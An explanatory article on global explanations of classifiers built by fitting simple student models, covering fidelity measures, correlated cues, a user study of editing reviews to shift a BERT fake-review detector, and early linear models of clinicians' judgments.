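# Global explanations of classifiers as input-output associations: how they are extracted and what they can miss

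## What a global explanation is and how it is scored

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A fake-review detector, for example, labels each product review as fake or genuine. Most classifiers compute a score for each class, often a number between 0 and 1 that people read as a probability, and then choose the class with the highest score. With two classes, they can instead compare a single score with a threshold. The scores may depend on millions of learned numbers, and people can rarely work out which kinds of review the detector flags by inspecting those numbers.

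The alternative is to study inputs and outputs. A cue is a feature of the input that may go with a particular output, such as a word, a number on a form or a patch of an image. An input-output association is a regularity across many inputs between a cue and the classifier's output, whatever its cause. For example, the detector might flag reviews with the word "amazing" far more often than reviews without it. A global explanation collects these associations to summarise the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset. It might be a list of words with weights, a small decision tree, a set of curves or a few sentences of plain English.

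A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, usually with attributions, which are numbers measuring how much each part of the input contributed to that output. An applicant whose loan a bank's model rejected wants a local explanation, while an auditor deciding whether the bank should use the model at all needs a broader, global one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, similarly say that local explanations suit a decision maker who plans to review every decision, and that global ones suit checking a model before it starts making decisions without a human.

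Debugging is another use. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, recommends global methods to modellers looking for faults, because these methods describe average behaviour. However, a cue that raises the score for half the inputs and lowers it for the rest can seem to have no effect on average. Some people use the model only to learn about the data. A medical researcher, for example, may train a classifier on patient records in the hope that a summary of it will show something about the disease. This works only to the extent that the classifier has picked up the pattern.

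### Fitting a student

A common way to get a global explanation of a classifier is to train a second, simpler model to imitate it. The classifier is the teacher and the simpler model is the student, though much of the literature calls them the "black box" and the "surrogate".

1. Collect inputs, preferably of the kind the teacher will meet in use.
2. Run the teacher on each one and record its output, either the class or the score. The true labels play no part.
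3. Choose a class of models that people can read.
4. Within that class, find the student with the smallest mismatch to the recorded outputs, plus a penalty for complexity.
5. Read off the result, for instance the cues with the largest weights.

Step 4 in symbols:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,g(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the teacher, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the inputs, and $f(x_i)$ is the recorded output for input $i$. $G$ is the readable class, and $g$ is any candidate in it. The function $\ell$ measures the mismatch on one input, such as the squared difference between two scores, or 1 when two classes differ and 0 when they match. $\Omega(g)$ measures complexity, which could be the number of cues used, the sum of the squared weights or the depth of a tree. The number $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much mismatch the analyst will accept for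 a simpler student, and "arg min" means that $\hat g$ is the candidate with the smallest total. The penalty is included because the best possible imitator is a copy of the teacher, which would be just as unreadable. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms for a local student, but takes the average over a neighbourhood of one input.

The simplest choice for $G$ is the linear model, $g(x)=b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_px_p$, where $x_j$ now stands for the value of cue $j$, the weight $w_j$ is that cue's coefficient, and $b$ is a constant. Ranking cues by coefficient makes sense only if the cues share a scale. For example, the same effect of account age has a much smaller coefficient when age is measured in days rather than years. An additive model is more flexible because its score is a sum of functions of single features, and these functions can be curved. A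 review's length can then raise the score up to a point and lower it afterwards. Neither model can represent an interaction, in which the effect of one cue depends on the value of another, as when "good" follows "not". The analyst can add the pair as a separate cue, but has to think of it first. Trees and if-then rules can represent interactions, but they grow longer as they include more of them.

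The teacher affects how well a readable student can match it. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method that fits one linear student to a classifier that can assign several labels to the same input. Across five benchmark datasets and six classifiers, FLEX reached an AUC above 0.92 in all but the most non-linear configurations. (AUC measures how well scores rank members of a class above non-members; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The match improved steadily as the student kept more features.

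Approximating a classifier is easier near a single input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out that a linear model may closely follow a curved boundary between classes within the right small region but not along its whole length. Yao and colleagues warn that a global student can also hide differences in how the classifier treats different kinds of input, and they advise flagging the regions where the student is unreliable. For example, a detector might apply quite different rules to one-line reviews and long ones, and a single set of weights would then describe some blend of the two.

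### Fidelity and its baseline

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats the black box's outcome as the oracle, so a student earns credit for reproducing the teacher's mistakes and loses it for getting right what the teacher got wrong. For classes, the usual figure is the rate of agreement:

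$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat g(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they differ. Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as one minus the expected mismatch, which comes to the same thing when the mismatch is 0 or 1. Usage varies, annoyingly. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which builds a global explanation out of many local ones, gives the name fidelity to the average mismatch itself, so that lower is better.

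An agreement rate should be compared with a baseline. Suppose the detector labels 85% of reviews genuine. A student that always answers "genuine" agrees with the teacher on 85% of inputs but explains nothing. A student with 88% agreement disagrees on 12% of inputs instead of 15%, a reduction of one fifth. Another remedy is to compute agreement separately for each class, which *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reports as one practice for imbalanced data. The constant student then scores 100% on the reviews that the teacher labels genuine and 0% on those it labels fake.

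For scores, the usual figure is R-squared, which has a baseline built in:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\hat g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

Now $f$ and $\hat g$ stand for scores, and $\bar f$ is the teacher's average score. The denominator is the squared error of a student that always predicts that average. An R-squared of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the student does no better than the constant prediction. A negative value means it does worse, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes for local students.

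A student can have high class agreement with its teacher but a low R-squared, or the reverse. Suppose the class threshold is 0.5. If the teacher scores half the inputs 0.99 and the other half 0.01, and the student scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the classes always match, yet R-squared is about 0.04. If the teacher instead scores 80% of inputs at 0.51, 10% at 0.99 and 10% at 0.01, and the student copies the extreme scores exactly but gives 0.49 to the rest, R-squared is above 0.99, yet the classes agree on only one input in five. A reported "99% fidelity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

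The stated set of inputs matters because a fidelity score holds only for inputs of that kind. Analysts should measure fidelity on inputs held out from the fitting. Under distribution shift, when a model or summary is applied to inputs that differ from those used to fit it, a student can diverge from its teacher even though neither has changed. A student can also match its teacher without predicting real outcomes accurately. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) makes this distinction and calls the R-squared of a linear student's fit to a network the network's linearity score.

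### Three claims about a cue

Suppose the student of the fake-review detector gives a large positive weight to the brand name. A reader could easily infer any of three claims from that weight, each of which needs different evidence.

One is that the cue is associated with the true label, meaning that fake reviews mention the brand more often than genuine ones do. Anyone with labelled reviews can check this by counting, without running the detector, and it can hold even if the detector ignores brand names.

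Another claim is that the cue is associated with the model's output. In the detector's case, this means that it flags a larger share of the reviews that mention the brand than of the reviews that don't. Checking this requires the detector's outputs but no labels.

People usually want to claim that the model relies on the cue, meaning that changing the cue alone would change the output. For example, deleting only the brand name from a review would change the detector's score. An association between the cue and the output doesn't establish this, because reviews that name the brand might also tend to be long, and the detector might respond only to length. A model can also rely on a cue that has no association with its output. Suppose two cues each appear in half the inputs, independently of each other, and a teacher flags an input when exactly one of them is present. Changing either cue alone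 always flips the output. But the teacher flags half the inputs that contain a given cue and half of those that lack it, so the best linear student gives both cues a weight of zero.

A student's coefficients directly support only a claim about the teacher's outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) holds that such approximations show trends in how predictions relate to features, and that people should stop calling them explanations. That is a bit severe, since a trend over a whole dataset is often useful, and a coefficient is usually more informative than a raw count. For example, the fit can compare long reviews that name the brand with long reviews that don't, and the weight on the brand name may shrink to zero. This works only if the analyst has included length as a cue and the dataset contains long reviews that don't name the brand or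 short reviews that do.

### Two cues that always occur together

Suppose cues A and B are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and every input in the dataset has either both or neither. The teacher uses only A, and its score is $4A$. The student is linear with no constant term, $g=w_AA+w_BB$. Since $B=A$ throughout the data, $g=(w_A+w_B)A$, and the student reproduces every output exactly whenever $w_A+w_B=4$. For example, $w_A$ and $w_B$ could be 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 7 and −3.

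The penalty has to break the tie. With a squared penalty, $\Omega=w_A^2+w_B^2$, the pair 4 and 0 costs 16 while 2 and 2 costs 8, the least of any pair with the right total. So the weight splits equally. (The penalty also pulls the total slightly below 4. If half the inputs contain the cues and $\lambda=0.01$, squared-error fitting gives weights of about 1.98 each and an R-squared of 0.9998. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the weights approach 2 and the match becomes perfect.)

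| Input | Teacher's score | Student with weights 4, 0 | Student with weights 2, 2 | Student with weights 0, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cues | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A alone (B deleted) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B alone (A deleted) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The dataset contains only inputs of the kinds in the top two rows, where all three students match the teacher perfectly. The bottom two rows show which features the teacher relies on. The equal-weight student predicts that deleting B alone would halve the score, but the teacher's score wouldn't change. If the threshold for a flag is 3, the student wrongly predicts that deleting B would remove the flag. If the threshold is 1, it instead wrongly predicts that the flag would remain after deleting A, when the teacher's score would drop to zero.

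Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved more generally that any strictly convex penalty, such as the squared penalty, gives identical cues identical weights. Under the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, every split of the same total between non-negative weights is equally good, so details of the software may decide which cue the analyst sees. Equal splitting can also hide cues that have many duplicates. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* states that, under the squared penalty, each of $k$ identical predictors gets $1/k$ of the weight it would get alone. Ten interchangeable cues would share our total of 4 at 0.4 each, and a reader who looked only at the top of the list might miss them all.

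Dropping the penalty doesn't help. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) discusses a simulation in which two nearly identical features, both irrelevant to the outcome, received weights of 0.36 and −0.36. These weights nearly cancel wherever the features agree, so the features barely affect the fit, but a naive reader would count both as important. Collecting more inputs of the same kind doesn't help either if the features match exactly. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that the importance of a variable that correlates perfectly with the others cannot be estimated, and that a confidence interval for it would have infinite length.

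An input that contains only one of the cues does help. An analyst who can run the teacher can delete B, keep A and see that the score stays at 4. With only a log of past outputs, the analyst will learn of the error only if a distribution shift brings in inputs with one cue and not the other. With the threshold at 3, a new batch in which a tenth of the inputs contain A alone would cut the equal-weight student's agreement with the teacher from 100% to 90%.

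Cues in real datasets rarely coincide perfectly, but they overlap enough for the problem to matter. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) advises checking the correlations between inputs before drawing conclusions from a student. This check is needed even when fidelity is high. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match a classifier on every input and still mislead people about whether to trust it. To show how this could happen in bail decisions, they built a classifier that used race and gender, then an explanation that left both out and used features experts expect to see, such as prior jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw that explanation than when they saw the classifier's own rules.

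## A linear student of a fake-review detector

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) showed people the largest weights of a linear student. The teacher was BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained further to label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed BERT's label for a review, then edited the review to make BERT less confident in that label. Seeing the student's weights helped them a good deal with the editing, but the study detected no improvement in their guessing.

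### The reviews and the student

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, built the first half of the dataset. They collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each for 400 fake ones. The workers were told to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive customer review. A later batch of negative reviews brought the total to 1,600, half of them fake.

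People do badly on this task. Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge 160 of the reviews, and their accuracy ranged from 53% to 62%, where chance is 50%. One of them called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. In Arora and colleagues' tests, BERT reached 89.8%, and a logistic regression (a linear model whose score is converted to a probability) reached 87.8% from single words alone. Arora and colleagues chose the task partly because people have few useful preconceptions about it. If participants could spot fakes unaided, they would often guess BERT's label correctly without learning anything about BERT.

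To make the student, the researchers downloaded about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, ran BERT on them and fitted a linear model to its predictions. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of these reviews. The researchers then picked the 20 words with the largest weights for each class, giving 40 cue words to show to participants.

The student's feature list was not published, but Ott and colleagues printed the strongest features of a linear classifier they had trained on the original 800 reviews. Its top cues for fake reviews included "chicago", "my", "luxury", "vacation" and "husband", and its top cues for genuine ones included "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small". Ott and colleagues suggest that people who have never seen a hotel struggle to invent its layout, so they write about the occasion and their companions.

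### Two local methods for comparison

Other participants saw attributions from one of two popular local methods. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a linear student to the neighbourhood of a single input. For a review, it works roughly like this:

1. Make many copies of the review, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the teacher on every copy and record its score.
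3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Use each word's coefficient as its attribution.

The word "my" can get a large attribution in one review and a small one in another, but a global linear student has a single coefficient for it across all reviews.

Integrated gradients requires access to the inside of the teacher. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers, so a program can move a review gradually from a neutral reference, such as blank text, to its actual form. Along the way the program keeps measuring the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as each number changes. The attribution of number $i$ is

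$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the review, $x'$ is the reference and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the review. In Arora and colleagues' version, $F$ is the logarithm of the probability that BERT gives to its predicted label. Adding up the attributions of a word's numbers gives the attribution of the word, and all the attributions together sum to $F(x)-F(x')$.

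A word's attribution from integrated gradients or LIME can differ from the effect of deleting that word. Suppose a toy score is $F=x_1x_2$, where each $x$ is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent, and a review contains both words. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, gives each word an attribution of ½. So does LIME, if all four combinations of the two words count equally in the fit. But deleting either word lowers the score from 1 to 0. Both methods split the effect of the interaction between the two words, so someone who used the attributions to edit the review would underestimate the effect of a single deletion.

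### The experiment

The study had 173 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, in seven groups of about 25. Five groups worked with BERT and two with the logistic regression. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, with one test review after every two training reviews. A training round went as follows:

1. The participant read a review and guessed the model's label.
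2. The screen then showed the model's label, its confidence and, except in the control groups, an explanation.
3. The participant had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the model's confidence fell, preferably far enough to flip the label. The confidence and the explanation updated as the text changed.

Test rounds had the same two tasks and the same live feedback on confidence, but no explanation. Showing one could give away the answer, since the model probably labels a review with mostly "fake" highlights as fake.

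The highlights marked words in the review according to their attributions. One BERT group saw highlights from the student's coefficients, and another saw the same highlights plus the list of 40 cue words. Edits had to leave the guest's experience unchanged. For example, participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", but couldn't add that the staff were unfriendly. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each participant saw the model's output on about 225 different texts. Even the control groups therefore had many chances to learn by trial and error.

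The results for BERT were:

| What participants saw in training | Guesses correct | Labels flipped, training | Labels flipped, test | Confidence drop, training (points) | Confidence drop, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
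| Student highlights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Student highlights and cue list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

The group with the cue list flipped 31.6% of test labels, compared with 12.4% in the control group. With ten test reviews per person, that is roughly 79 flips against 31. After adjusting for differences between the sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated the gain at 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). The cue list also increased the reduction in the classifier's confidence by 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9). These intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the statistical model did not account for differences between individuals, and edits by the same person aren't independent. The effect is probably large enough to remain after correcting for this.

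Integrated gradients helped while participants could see the highlights, but the benefit was nearly gone by the test rounds. LIME didn't help in either phase, though participants don't seem to have ignored its highlights. The LIME group's first substitution fell on a word in the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the group shown the student's highlights, but following LIME's highlights changed BERT's confidence less.

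Because BERT ran on the edited text, a fall in its confidence is evidence about what it relies on, which an agreement rate can't provide. But the evidence applies to whole edits rather than individual words. Changing "My husband and I" to "We" removes "my", "husband" and "I", which were all among the strongest fake cues in Ott and colleagues' classifier. If BERT relied on only one of them, the participant would see the same drop. Finding out which words mattered to BERT would require deleting single words across many reviews, which a computer could do without participants.

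### Global scope or a list of words?

Arora and colleagues' main conclusion is that a global linear student helped people manipulate BERT, while popular local explanations did not. But the group with the best results had both a global explanation and a list of words, and the LIME and integrated-gradients groups had neither. The fairer comparison is between the groups that saw only highlights.

On that comparison, the student still looks better, but the evidence is weaker. Its highlights raised the share of flipped test labels by 7.3 points over the control group (interval −0.8 to 15.4) and confidence reduction by 5.0 points (interval −0.7 to 10.7). Both p-values fall between the usual threshold of 0.05 and 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.) The corresponding estimates for flips were 1.2 points for integrated gradients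 and −4.4 for LIME. So roughly 11 points of the best group's 18.7-point gain appeared only when the researchers added the list.

The logistic regression groups showed a similar pattern. The highlights came from the model's own coefficients, so their fidelity was perfect. In training, participants who saw them flipped 36.7% of labels, compared with 8.2% in the control group. At test, with the highlights removed, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. The average fall in confidence at test was about 3 points greater for participants who had trained with highlights than for the control group. The paper's text calls this difference significant at the 0.05 level, but its table of effects marks it only at 0.1, with an interval that includes zero. Even a perfect global explanation, delivered as highlights, left participants with little they could use without it.

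The list probably helped in part because it suggested words to add to a fake review to make it pass as genuine, while highlights can only mark words already there. It supplied 20 candidates for each direction. At test, about 18% of the group's insertions and about 17% of its deletions contained a cue word. Arora and colleagues don't give the same figures for people who never saw the list, so it is hard to say how many of those edits came from memory. If the list included words as common as "my", people would have made some of those edits anyway.

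A list is also easier to study than colours scattered over 20 reviews. An analyst could make a list from LIME too, by averaging its attributions for each word over thousands of reviews and showing participants the top 20 words for each class. The experiment had no group that saw such a list, so it shows that this student with this list worked, but not how much of the benefit came from fitting one model to the whole dataset.

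### What to compare 88.2% with

The student's seemingly high agreement rate should be compared with that of a baseline that always gives BERT's more common label. Arora and colleagues don't report how often BERT labelled the added reviews genuine. It may well have done so for most of them, because they came from TripAdvisor, which had supplied only the genuine half of the original data.

| Share of added reviews BERT labelled genuine | Agreement from always answering "genuine" | Net reduction in disagreement from the linear student |
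|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 70% | 70% | 61% |
| 85% | 85% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | −18% |

If nearly all the added reviews were genuine and BERT mislabelled them at its overall error rate of about 10%, it would have labelled about 90% of them genuine, and the constant student would have agreed with BERT more often than the linear one did. The share BERT labelled genuine might be much lower, because the new reviews could differ from the old ones in date or style, and those differences might lead BERT to label some of them fake. Measuring agreement separately for each label would clear this up, as would measuring it on reviews held out from the fitting, since the 88.2% covers the whole downloaded set.

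Another useful baseline is a linear model trained without the teacher's outputs. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) included one in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. Their teacher was DR-CAML, a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They fitted a separate linear student for each of 8,922 codes, and also trained logistic regressions on the same records using the true codes. Measured against DR-CAML's yes-or-no predictions on held-out summaries, the students had an average AUC of 0.980 across codes, compared with 0.734 for the logistic regressions. The students therefore captured much about DR-CAML that the logistic regressions did not.

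For the hotel reviews, the published accuracies give only rough bounds on how often the logistic regression and BERT agree. On the original test set, the logistic regression was wrong on 12.2% of reviews and BERT on 10.2%. With two classes, the models disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If their errors never overlapped, they would disagree on 22.4% of reviews and agree on 77.6%. If the logistic regression made every error that BERT made, they would agree on 98%. A linear model trained without BERT could therefore have matched it about as often as the student did, though these bounds are for a different set of reviews.

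The 40 words might be cues that any decent classifier would learn from these reviews. In that case they would still describe BERT, but fitting a student to BERT's outputs would have been unnecessary. An extra group of participants could have tested this by using the top words of the ordinary logistic regression. If that group had flipped as many of BERT's labels, the student would have added nothing.

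The editing results stand whatever the right baseline is, since participants tried out their edits on BERT itself.

### Why people could edit but not predict

Forward simulation means predicting a model's output from an input, and many researchers treat it as a test of whether someone understands the model. No explanation in Arora and colleagues' study clearly improved participants' forward simulation of either BERT or the logistic regression. A participant who has learned that "my" pushes BERT towards "fake" still knows far too little to predict how BERT will classify a 120-word review.

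For a linear model the difference is easy to state. Its score is $b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and to predict the label a person needs the sign of the whole sum. To choose an edit, they need only the sign of one weight, because deleting a word that appears once changes the score by $-w_j$ whatever the rest of the review contains. Suppose someone knows exactly the weights that account for a share $r$ of the variation in scores, and nothing about the rest. If the known and unknown parts are independent, roughly normal and centred on the threshold, then guessing from the known part alone succeeds with probability

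$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt r$$

With $r=0.1$ this is about 60%, and with $r=0.5$ it is still only 75%. Yet the same person knows which way every edit to a known word will move the score. BERT isn't linear, so the effects of edits on its score are less predictable, but the asymmetry should hold for any model that uses many weak cues.

The memory and arithmetic required make guessing harder still, because a model of hotel reviews has thousands of features. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on models of property prices, in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

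The study's design also favoured editing. Participants could watch the confidence change and undo a bad edit, but each guess was final. The guessing score covers all 30 reviews, including the first, which participants guessed before seeing any explanation, so any later improvement is diluted. Arora and colleagues did not find an improvement in guessing, but their results do not rule out a worthwhile one. The estimated effect of the student's highlights on guessing was 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 8.8.

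Editing an input isn't always easier than predicting its label. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested global explanations on 340 people, using neural networks that classified wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible. Participants saw the weights of a linear student, the rules of a decision-tree student or both. They had to predict the network's label, or change one attribute so that the label flipped, and they did worse at flipping the label than at predicting it. This conflicts less with Arora and colleagues' results than it seems to, because the tasks differed. Each wine or mushroom had only six attributes, so participants could work out the weighted sum, and they had to flip the label with a single change. In the hotel study, participants could rewrite freely while seeing the model's confidence live, and every small reduction in confidence counted towards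 the average.

Rawshan and colleagues also found that the better format depended on the data. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes didn't. People found the rules harder to recall than to read, and they predicted less well when they had to work from memory, as Arora and colleagues' participants did in every test round.

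People can sometimes predict a model's behavior even when it uses many cues. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explanations, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People did well, even with algorithms built on large language models, when they knew the concept behind the ranking, it was a single concept, and they applied it much as the algorithm did. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for some simple algorithms that counted terms. Most people don't already have a concept that combines "husband", "luxury" and few mentions of bathrooms, and although they have the concept of a fake review, they apply it very differently from BERT.

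Other user studies of global explanations have had mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the explanations improved understanding or curbed excessive trust in some studies but only added to the workload in others. The benefits tended to appear in tasks like predicting reoffending, while explanations helped little when users could check the answer by reading the source text. Hotel reviews don't fit neatly into either group, since people can read the text but can't tell from it whether the review is fake. The value of an explanation also depends on what people want to know. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations European data protection law calls for, experts said that a global chart for a credit model didn't add to their understanding, and one complained that it didn't refer to the customer's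 own case.

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use trained models as stand-ins for the participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model on each type of explanation and compares its predictions with those of a model trained without explanations. This can show whether an explanation contains useful information, but it seems a poor guide to whether people would benefit, because a trained model can easily store thousands of word weights. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models used as stand-ins can also bypass the explanations altogether.

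### Cue words that puzzle readers

A correct cue can make no sense to the reader. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used the same hotel reviews to train people to spot fakes, so their participants judged whether a review was actually fake rather than how a model labelled it. In a preliminary study with 16 graduate students, 12 saw example reviews with important words highlighted. All 12 were confused about why those words mattered, and seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One recited that "my husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive, but said they could find no "rhyme or reason" for it.

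In the main experiments, each with 480 participants, people reached about 60% accuracy after a tutorial and about 70% when they also had coloured highlights, while the classifiers scored above 85%. Highlights from a linear classifier's coefficients helped people more than LIME highlights for BERT did, which resembles Arora and colleagues' result. But Lai and colleagues' linear highlights described a different model from BERT, so this is evidence that linear weights are useful for teaching, but little evidence of how well they explain BERT.

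Someone who has only memorised that "Chicago" signals a fake review can't tell where that cue will stop working. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be a specific comparison from a real traveller. If the cue works because people who invent a stay fall back on the name of the city, then the word to watch for in reviews of New York hotels is "New York". A reader who knows the reason can make that adjustment, but a list of coefficients doesn't include the reason.

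*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines ways to explain why a word predicts a class. The researchers trained logistic regressions to separate one-star from five-star Amazon reviews in five product categories, then picked out influential words whose association with positive or negative reviews would surprise people. "Problems" counted towards a positive review because buyers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" counted towards a negative one because people rarely mention that a car part fits but complain when it doesn't.

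Qu and colleagues then asked 300 people, in six groups of 50, which class each word was associated with. With no help, people were right half the time, which is chance, but the words had been chosen to be unintuitive, so this figure doesn't apply to cue words in general. A pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word made people more accurate, but they accepted the association without understanding it. They weren't significantly better at describing situations in which the word would carry that meaning, and they didn't find the chart more understandable or trustworthy than no help. The best results came from combining the chart with either example reviews or common phrases containing the word, and the phrases did more to help people describe valid situations.

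The word "problems" also shows how a linear student can mislead someone who edits text. Qu and colleagues' classifiers counted single words after removing very common ones, so "no more problems" was probably reduced to little more than "problems". The positive weight is correct for those classifiers, because adding the word raises the score. Suppose instead that the teacher were BERT, which takes context into account, and that a linear student of it gave "problems" the same positive weight because the word usually followed "no" or "without". Someone who relied on that weight and added "it has problems" to a review would probably lower BERT's score.

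## Linear models of human judges and of language models that judge text

Psychologists were fitting linear models to human judges about sixty years before anyone fitted one to the BERT review detector. The judges were often clinicians, and the cues were scores or symptoms in a patient's file. Psychologists also saw early on that an equation can reproduce people's judgments without describing how people reach them, which is the method's main limitation.

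### Hoffman's paramorphic models

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, explained how to build such a model. A judge sees the same list of numbers about every patient, and nothing else, and rates each patient. The analyst then fits a linear model that predicts the ratings from the numbers. If the ratings $J$ and the cues $x_1,\dots,x_k$ all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the student is

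$$\hat J=\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k$$

The correlation between $\hat J$ and $J$ is the multiple correlation $R$. On the data used to fit the model, $R^2$ is the R-squared defined earlier.

Hoffman converted the coefficients into relative weights:

$$w_i=\frac{\beta_i r_i}{R^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the correlation between cue $i$ and the ratings. These weights add up to 1, so they are easy to read as shares of importance. In one of his examples, the first cue correlates 0.4 with the ratings, the second correlates 0 with them, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The coefficients are 0.8 and −0.566, but the relative weights are 1 and 0. Hoffman preferred the relative weights because a cue can get a large coefficient even if the judge never saw it. However, the same correlations would arise from a judge who really did subtract 0.566 times the second cue. Changing that cue would change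 this judge's ratings, yet its relative weight would still be 0. Relative weights therefore don't measure reliance.

Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same people again several days later. The linear models' predictions correlated 0.95 and 0.83 with the judges' ratings, and the test-retest reliability of those ratings was 0.88 and 0.84. The models therefore predicted each judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeat ratings did.

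Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. The judge whom the linear model fitted better described their own weighting less accurately, with clear discrepancies on three of the nine cues. Another participant, a psychologist who rated sociability from eight personality scores, described a complicated method in which extreme scores counted most and some scores mattered only in pairs. An equation based on that description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, but a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

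Hoffman didn't conclude that the psychologist was adding up scores. The equations $J=x+y$ and $J=\sqrt{x^2+y^2+2xy}$ give the same answer whenever $x+y$ isn't negative, so no set of such ratings can show which one a judge is using. He called this kind of model paramorphic, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate with different crystal structures, so their chemical formula is correct but doesn't describe how the crystals are built.

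This problem is harder to resolve than that of two cues that always occur together. In that case, testing the teacher on an input with only one of the cues can reveal which one it relies on. Hoffman's two equations agree on every permitted input, so even a complete account of what the judge relies on would not determine the judge's actual procedure.

### Models that beat the clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a model trained to imitate a judge could be more accurate than the judge. He used data from Paul Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. A hospital or clinic had already diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic (an older label for conditions such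 as severe anxiety).

Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician's ratings without using the diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the model's predictions with the diagnoses. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the clinician they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians. Models fitted to only a tenth of the profiles were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of comparisons on the remaining profiles.

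Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas the equation applies the clinician's usual weights every time. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also cancels much of the noise. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a linear model of them did slightly worse, at 0.33.

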